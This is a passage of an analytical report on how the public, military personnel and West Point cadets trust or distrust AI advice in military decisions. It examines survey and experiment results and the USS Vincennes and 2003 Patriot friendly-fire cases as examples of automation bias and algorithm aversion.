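To study dignity, the researchers questioned 836 of the original participants a month later. They asked whether even terrorists deserve to be treated with dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automated execution device would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously than existing methods. People who agreed more strongly with these views were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but this relationship was not significant among those who had read that the autonomous drone was safer. The relationship is also partly circular, since someone who thinks that only humans should kill humans has almost stated a preference for the pilot.

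"Dignity" may be the wrong word for what troubled people. In the larger survey, 71% saw no difference between the drones with respect to dignity, but 41% considered it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to do so. Respondents in the latter group were more likely to prefer the pilot.

Military experts could react differently. They know how a strike is planned and may find a stated error rate less convincing. They may also care more about responsibility, because an investigation could end their careers. The experiment suggests testing them by fixing the error rates and seeing who still chooses the human. A later experiment by the same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, found that information about risk had similar effects in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether the enemy was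 a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, so the choice of Boko Haram probably did not distort the American results much.

### Who the public blames

Zwald and colleagues ran three experiments with representative samples of Americans. The more autonomous the machine was, the less participants blamed the drone operator for mistakes that killed civilians. Their interpersonal trust, the kind people place in one another, also fell, but their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed.

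People may shift some of the blame to the machine. In a study by Rael Dawtry and other psychologists at the University of Essex, people held robots more responsible for identical civilian deaths when the researchers described the robots as more advanced (*Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths*, 2024). The two results look like Sparrow's gap in practice, since people blame the operator less and may instead blame a machine that nobody can punish.

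If officers share this tendency, they could have a selfish reason to prefer autonomous weapons, because the machine would shield them from blame. But officers know that a military court can hold a commander to account whatever the public thinks. They may instead fear being blamed for a machine they could not control. Several Finnish officers insisted that a human must remain responsible for lethal force, but they did not say which of these outcomes worried them.

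### A survey of nine countries

The public objects to autonomous killing, but not to military AI in general. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

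| | AI supports decisions | A human remains involved | AI acts autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finds supply routes in satellite images | Recommends evacuation routes | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifies possible targets for air strikes | Suggests attack options during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

In every country, people on average rated the non-lethal uses higher than the lethal ones and rated autonomous killing lowest. But its average rating was below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. The question was about a defence system and didn't mention civilians or errors, so a weapon that sought out people in a town might well have scored lower.

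The survey also measured principled opposition, for example by asking whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. This opposition had almost no relationship with support for the six uses as a whole, but it predicted lower support for autonomous killing, with a standardised coefficient (which puts different measures on a common scale) of −0.17. Belief in the general benefits of AI was a much stronger predictor of support for that use, at 0.74. People who thought AI was riskier were slightly more supportive of its military uses. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these respondents may see AI as powerful and fear falling behind a rival, but a single survey can't confirm this.

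The American security practitioners surveyed in 2026 also distinguished autonomous killing from other military uses of AI. An officer's refusal to let a machine kill therefore doesn't imply a general distrust of military AI. General optimism about AI may affect officers' views less than the public's, because officers can judge a targeting program by its record instead of by their experience with a chatbot. Officers' other moral beliefs may also affect their trust, since Lushenko found more trust among those who thought their country had a duty to use such technology abroad.

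## How often people follow wrong advice and reject right advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) measured how often people misjudge a machine's advice, which their opinions of machines do not show. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task with right and wrong answers. Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to the West Point cadets.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

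Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. Three features told the two apart: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. The experiment had five steps:

1. Participants practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.
2. They then saw ten more pictures, five easier and five harder, for 10 or 7 seconds each. The researchers had partly or completely hidden some of the features.
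3. Participants answered "friendly" or "enemy".
4. A team member gave its own answer. The text introduced this adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said either that it had undergone extensive testing and training for the task or that its testing and training were still under way.
5. Participants saw their first answer again and could keep it or switch.

In about one trial in nine the team could not reach the participant, so there was no advice and the first answer stood.

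There was no real algorithm. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made it right or wrong at random, so the "well-tested" advisers were wrong about half the time, just like the others. Each piece of AI advice could lead to one of four outcomes:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant follows it | Correct use | Automation bias |
| Participant rejects it | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

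Labels such as automation bias depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, so good reasoning can count as a bias. Someone who can only guess should follow any adviser who seems more accurate than a coin toss, but this would count as automation bias in the study if the researchers had made that piece of advice wrong.

### The nine-country curve

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults each in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Russia and China. The Russian and Chinese samples included only people in cities. Participants identified 53% of the practice pictures correctly, hardly better than guessing. They changed their answer in 23% of the trials in which they received advice.

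Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as knowledge of AI increased. People who know nothing about AI would avoid it, people who know a little would overrate both AI and their own understanding, and people who know a lot would recognise its limits. This is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners are overconfident. To test this, they scored each person's knowledge of AI (with two quiz questions), familiarity with it and experience of using it, and combined the three scores into an index from 0 to 1.

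The table shows how likely people were to switch after advice from an AI, according to the researchers' statistical model:

| Background in AI | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve has the predicted shape, but it shows how often people switched, which is different from automation bias. Half the advice was right, so a person who switched more often may have both corrected and made more mistakes.

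The falling part of the curve is also based on few people. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, and about three-quarters scored below 0.31 on the combined index. The model's coefficients put the peak at about 0.42, so most participants were on the rising part. The unadjusted averages peak at a lower score, around 0.2.

Horowitz and Kahn also found better evidence that knowledge helps. Among people who had done badly in practice, AI advice changed some answers from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. The share of these changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. These people had the most to gain from advice, and those who knew more about AI seem to have chosen better when to take it.

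Participants who got every practice picture wrong switched their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every picture right. The best performers switched about 20% of the time for a well-tested AI and 16% for one still in testing, but about 24% for a well-tested human analyst. The wording about testing was the same for the AI and the analyst, so these skilled amateurs showed a mild preference for human judgement, though no lives were at stake in the task.

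### What the West Point percentages count

The paper compares 236 cadets with 702 civilians, all the people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In its tables, cadets switched in 14% of 2,072 trials with advice, and civilians in 23% of 6,254. The text gives rates about half as high, 6.5% and 11.6%, with no stated denominator. These may count only some of the switches, such as those on the easier pictures. The text's figures are useful for comparing groups or types of adviser, but not for estimating how often people switched.

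The main results concern AI advice on the easier pictures:

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in the comparison | 516 | 1,592 |
| Counted as automation bias | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

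The 3.9% and 9.0% appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. If half the advice was wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of about 258 trials (8%), and the public in 143 of about 796 (18%). These shares are close to those in the last row, which Kahn and colleagues estimated only from trials with wrong advice, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The 95% confidence intervals for that row are 4.4–12.1% for cadets and 15.0–21.3% for the public, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

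The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to believe. If cadets also received right advice in about 258 trials, 229 rejections would mean that they rejected it 89% of the time. For all of these to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 89% of those trials, which is far worse than guessing. The count almost certainly includes cadets who had no reason to switch because their first answer was right and matched the AI's advice.

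A rough correction assumes that cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice. The AI's advice would then have matched their answers in about 199 of the 258 trials with right advice. In the other 59 or so, right advice contradicted a wrong answer, and cadets rejected it in about 30, or half. The same calculation for the public gives about 304 rejections in 382 such trials, or 80%.

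But the cadets probably did worse with a time limit than during practice. If only 65% of their first answers were right, they rejected about two-thirds of the right advice that contradicted them. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the two groups were equally averse, but their count cannot establish this. The cadets may have been better than the public at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

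Both groups often kept a wrong answer after the AI had given them the right one. This doesn't necessarily mean they distrusted AI, since they might also have ignored correct advice from a person.

### Testing mattered more than the type of adviser

By the paper's measure, cadets switched their answers at a rate of .065 after advice from an AI and .061 after advice from a human analyst, a difference that chance could easily produce. Their reluctance to switch was therefore mostly reluctance to take advice from anyone. The public's rates were .121 for an AI and .111 for a human, also not significantly different.

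Cadets paid much more attention than the comparable public to how well tested the adviser was. They switched at a rate of .085 when it had been extensively tested and .046 when it was still in testing. The comparable public's rates were nearly the same in both cases (.117 and .114), although the full nine-country sample did react to this information.

Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' reaction as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The reaction was reasonable, since testing normally provides some evidence of quality. But in this experiment every adviser was no more accurate than a coin toss, so anyone who could identify the aircraft better than chance would have done best to ignore all the advice. The experiment shows that cadets use information about testing, and that they would be misled if it were false.

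The cadets' behaviour also differed from their stated opinions. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans (a gap of 6.9 percentage points), whereas among the public, agreement exceeded disagreement by 26.6 points. The cadets' survey answers alone would have suggested that they preferred human judgement, but they treated human and AI advisers almost alike when making decisions about an aircraft.

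### Can military education take the credit?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets followed wrong advice less often because of West Point's teaching, though they say they cannot prove it. Cadets also expect to use such systems in combat, which gives them a reason to learn how. If the teaching is the cause, other armies could copy it.

Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. People who are right 77% of the time need advice less than people who are right 52% of the time. After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than the public's. This makes skill a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a score from five pictures is a crude measure. Someone who is good at recognising aircraft can easily get two wrong, and someone who is guessing has about a one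 in five chance of getting at least four right.

Knowledge of AI is not a convincing explanation either. The cadets scored 0.41 on the index of AI background, compared with 0.25 for the public, but in the same analysis people with higher scores were no less likely to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues say that cadets have moved further along the nine-country curve towards good calibration. That fits the simple averages, in which reliance on AI peaks at a score of around 0.2, but on the fitted curve it peaks almost exactly at the cadets' score. The two studies also weighted the parts of the index differently, so the cadets' place on the curve is uncertain.

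The two groups also answered three years apart, the public in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much. The first point is sound, but the experiment also measured how people react to the word "AI", which meant something different to many people by 2025. If Horowitz and Kahn's theory is right, members of the public who had learned a little about AI since 2022 might have relied on it more, which would have widened the gap.

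The trials with human advisers make the time gap and AI lessons less likely explanations. Cadets also switched about half as often as the public after advice from human analysts, and chatbots or a course on AI would not obviously make people ignore human analysts. General self-reliance, better recognition of aircraft or more effort would explain the difference more simply. The cadets may have tried harder because the survey came through their own course, although they earned a small bonus in marks for finishing it, whether or not their answers were right. West Point also selects its students, so they may have differed from other young people before they arrived.

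The best evidence that military education explains the results is the cadets' attention to testing, because the academy teaches them to base their confidence in a system on evidence about it. But careful reading could also explain this attention, since people who read the survey more carefully would be more likely to notice the sentence about testing. A stronger study would give cadets the task before and after a course on AI and compare them with cadets who take the course later.

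Most armed forces could not expect the same results today. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, said the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". He still thought the study suggested that training could reduce automation bias. The researchers recommend repeating the study with sergeants, other services and officers later in their careers.

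### Why serving personnel may still prefer a human

The cadets treated AI and human advisers alike, while the Israeli personnel in the targeting experiments were less willing to approve strikes when the information came from software. Both results can be right because the studies gave people very different tasks.

An aircraft can be identified definitively by its wing shape, so someone who has seen the picture can check the advice. By contrast, the Israeli participants had to judge a report about a target and decide whether the attack was worth the harm to civilians. People who can't check the facts have to rely more on the source.

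The tasks also differed in how people could act on their doubts. Someone who distrusts a proposed strike can refuse to approve it, which looks like the safe choice. In the aircraft task, neither "friendly" nor "enemy" is a safe answer, because both are commitments and the study counted both kinds of mistake equally. In a real air-defence unit, the two mistakes would do different amounts of harm, and an officer might accept a machine's classification of "friendly" but want a person to confirm "enemy".

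The cadets also answered before they heard any advice. People who have committed to an answer may defend it against any adviser, which could hide a modest difference between AI and human advice. No lives were at stake, so the task could not reveal wariness of machines that appears only in dangerous decisions.

The experiment probably also understates automation bias among operators who use a system for a long time. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and half the advice was wrong. An operator who has seen a system be right for months has more reason to trust it than a cadet does after five pictures. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies.

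Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the study could not detect errors of omission, such as missing a danger because the machine gave no warning.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

The USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis, and the official US investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports part of that account. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending and took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain had only a few minutes to decide, while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats.

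However, Aegis displayed the aircraft's altitude, course and transponder code, and the crew had to work out from these that it was an airliner. They went against correct information, but apparently not because they distrusted the system. They misread or misreported the display, and the mistaken identification then spread through the control room.

The case therefore shows how much harm people can do by failing to use correct information, but it is a poor example of algorithm aversion. The crew believed they were acting on the system's data, so trusting Aegis more might not have saved the airliner. A clearer display, or someone assigned to recheck the altitude, might have saved it.

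### Patriot, 2003

The Patriot shootdowns during the invasion of Iraq are a better-documented case of the opposite error. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot can't fire until a person authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot units shot down both aircraft, killing three aircrew.

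*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) draws on the classified reports of the official boards of inquiry. Hawley was an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory. The general in charge of Army air-defence training was worried about what he called the operators' "absolute trust in automation", and had asked Hawley's team to explain what had made the accidents possible.

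Hawley traced that trust to decisions made long before the war. Trials had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not cover this in operators' training. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its units adopted a culture of reacting quickly, firing early and "trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of routine drills, and inexperienced people often held key positions. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the system was too lethal for crews with so little training.

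Similarly, Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other aircraft had "atrophied", according to a 2003 Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

Hawley diagnosed automation bias but warned against putting much of the blame on the operators, who did what the Army had taught them. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by the Pentagon's outside advisers, likewise says that operators had learned to trust the software and that the system worked largely automatically. It lists other causes as well, including the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft, which performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and weak communications, which often left a battery with little outside information. Automation bias was therefore probably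 only part of the explanation, though the board cautions that there was often too little evidence to establish the exact causes.

In this war, real targets were so rare that trusting Patriot when it proposed a target was dangerous, even if it identified aircraft almost perfectly. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Even if each sortie gave Patriot only one chance to make a mistake, two shootdowns would be an error rate of about 1 in 20,000. Yet two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

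### A human check that fired the missile

The second shootdown happened after commanders had added a human check. After the loss of the Tornado, units put their launchers on standby (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready, which was meant to give people a chance to check the target again.

Radar interference then made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for a possible shot. He had forgotten, or did not know, that the battery under his command was in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found the F/A-18.

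The officer had not meant to approve a shot, so this was more than a case of accepting bad advice. The step that was supposed to protect against the software's mistakes set off the launch. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand because it thought he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch and had not done so. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and based on hindsight.

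The general who requested the study described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley says that people are very bad at staying alert through long periods when nothing happens, and that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one. The cadets' experiment could not test this kind of fatigue. It did suggest that trained users pay attention to how well a system has been tested, but that would not have helped Patriot crews who never learned the test results.

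### From too much trust to almost none

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, withdrew the units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. They then needed permission for each shot, and a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to obtain it, so Patriot was in effect offline. In his CNAS article, Scharre considers this loss of trust worse than the shootdowns. His view is easiest to defend on the basis of the risk it created. Nobody died as a result, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, but commanders could not have known that in advance.

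Whether this was algorithm aversion depends on what Patriot was trusted to do. The Defense Science Board judged eight of its nine interceptions of real ballistic missiles successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Withdrawing the system because of two aircraft left troops exposed to a threat it handled well, at a time when the coalition feared chemical warheads.

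But a narrower restriction might not have worked. Patriot had mistaken the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, so an order to fire only at ballistic missiles would not have saved its pilot. Until someone understood the fault, commanders had no reliable way to tell which shots they could trust, so a temporary halt was defensible. The similar restrictions that Hawley said were still in place in 2017 are harder to judge, because by then the Army had had years to test for such faults.

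The Army changed some of its training. Operators now learn to question the system and look for evidence against its classifications, and they practise on incidents like those of 2003. But Hawley reported that the training was not much longer, that people still moved to other jobs before becoming expert, and that similar mistakes still occurred in trials when events did not follow the script.

He wants crews to learn from difficult exercises when to trust Patriot and when to check again. He does not conclude that people should approve every shot. If many ballistic missiles attacked at once, operators who insisted on checking each one could be overwhelmed, and people could die as a result.
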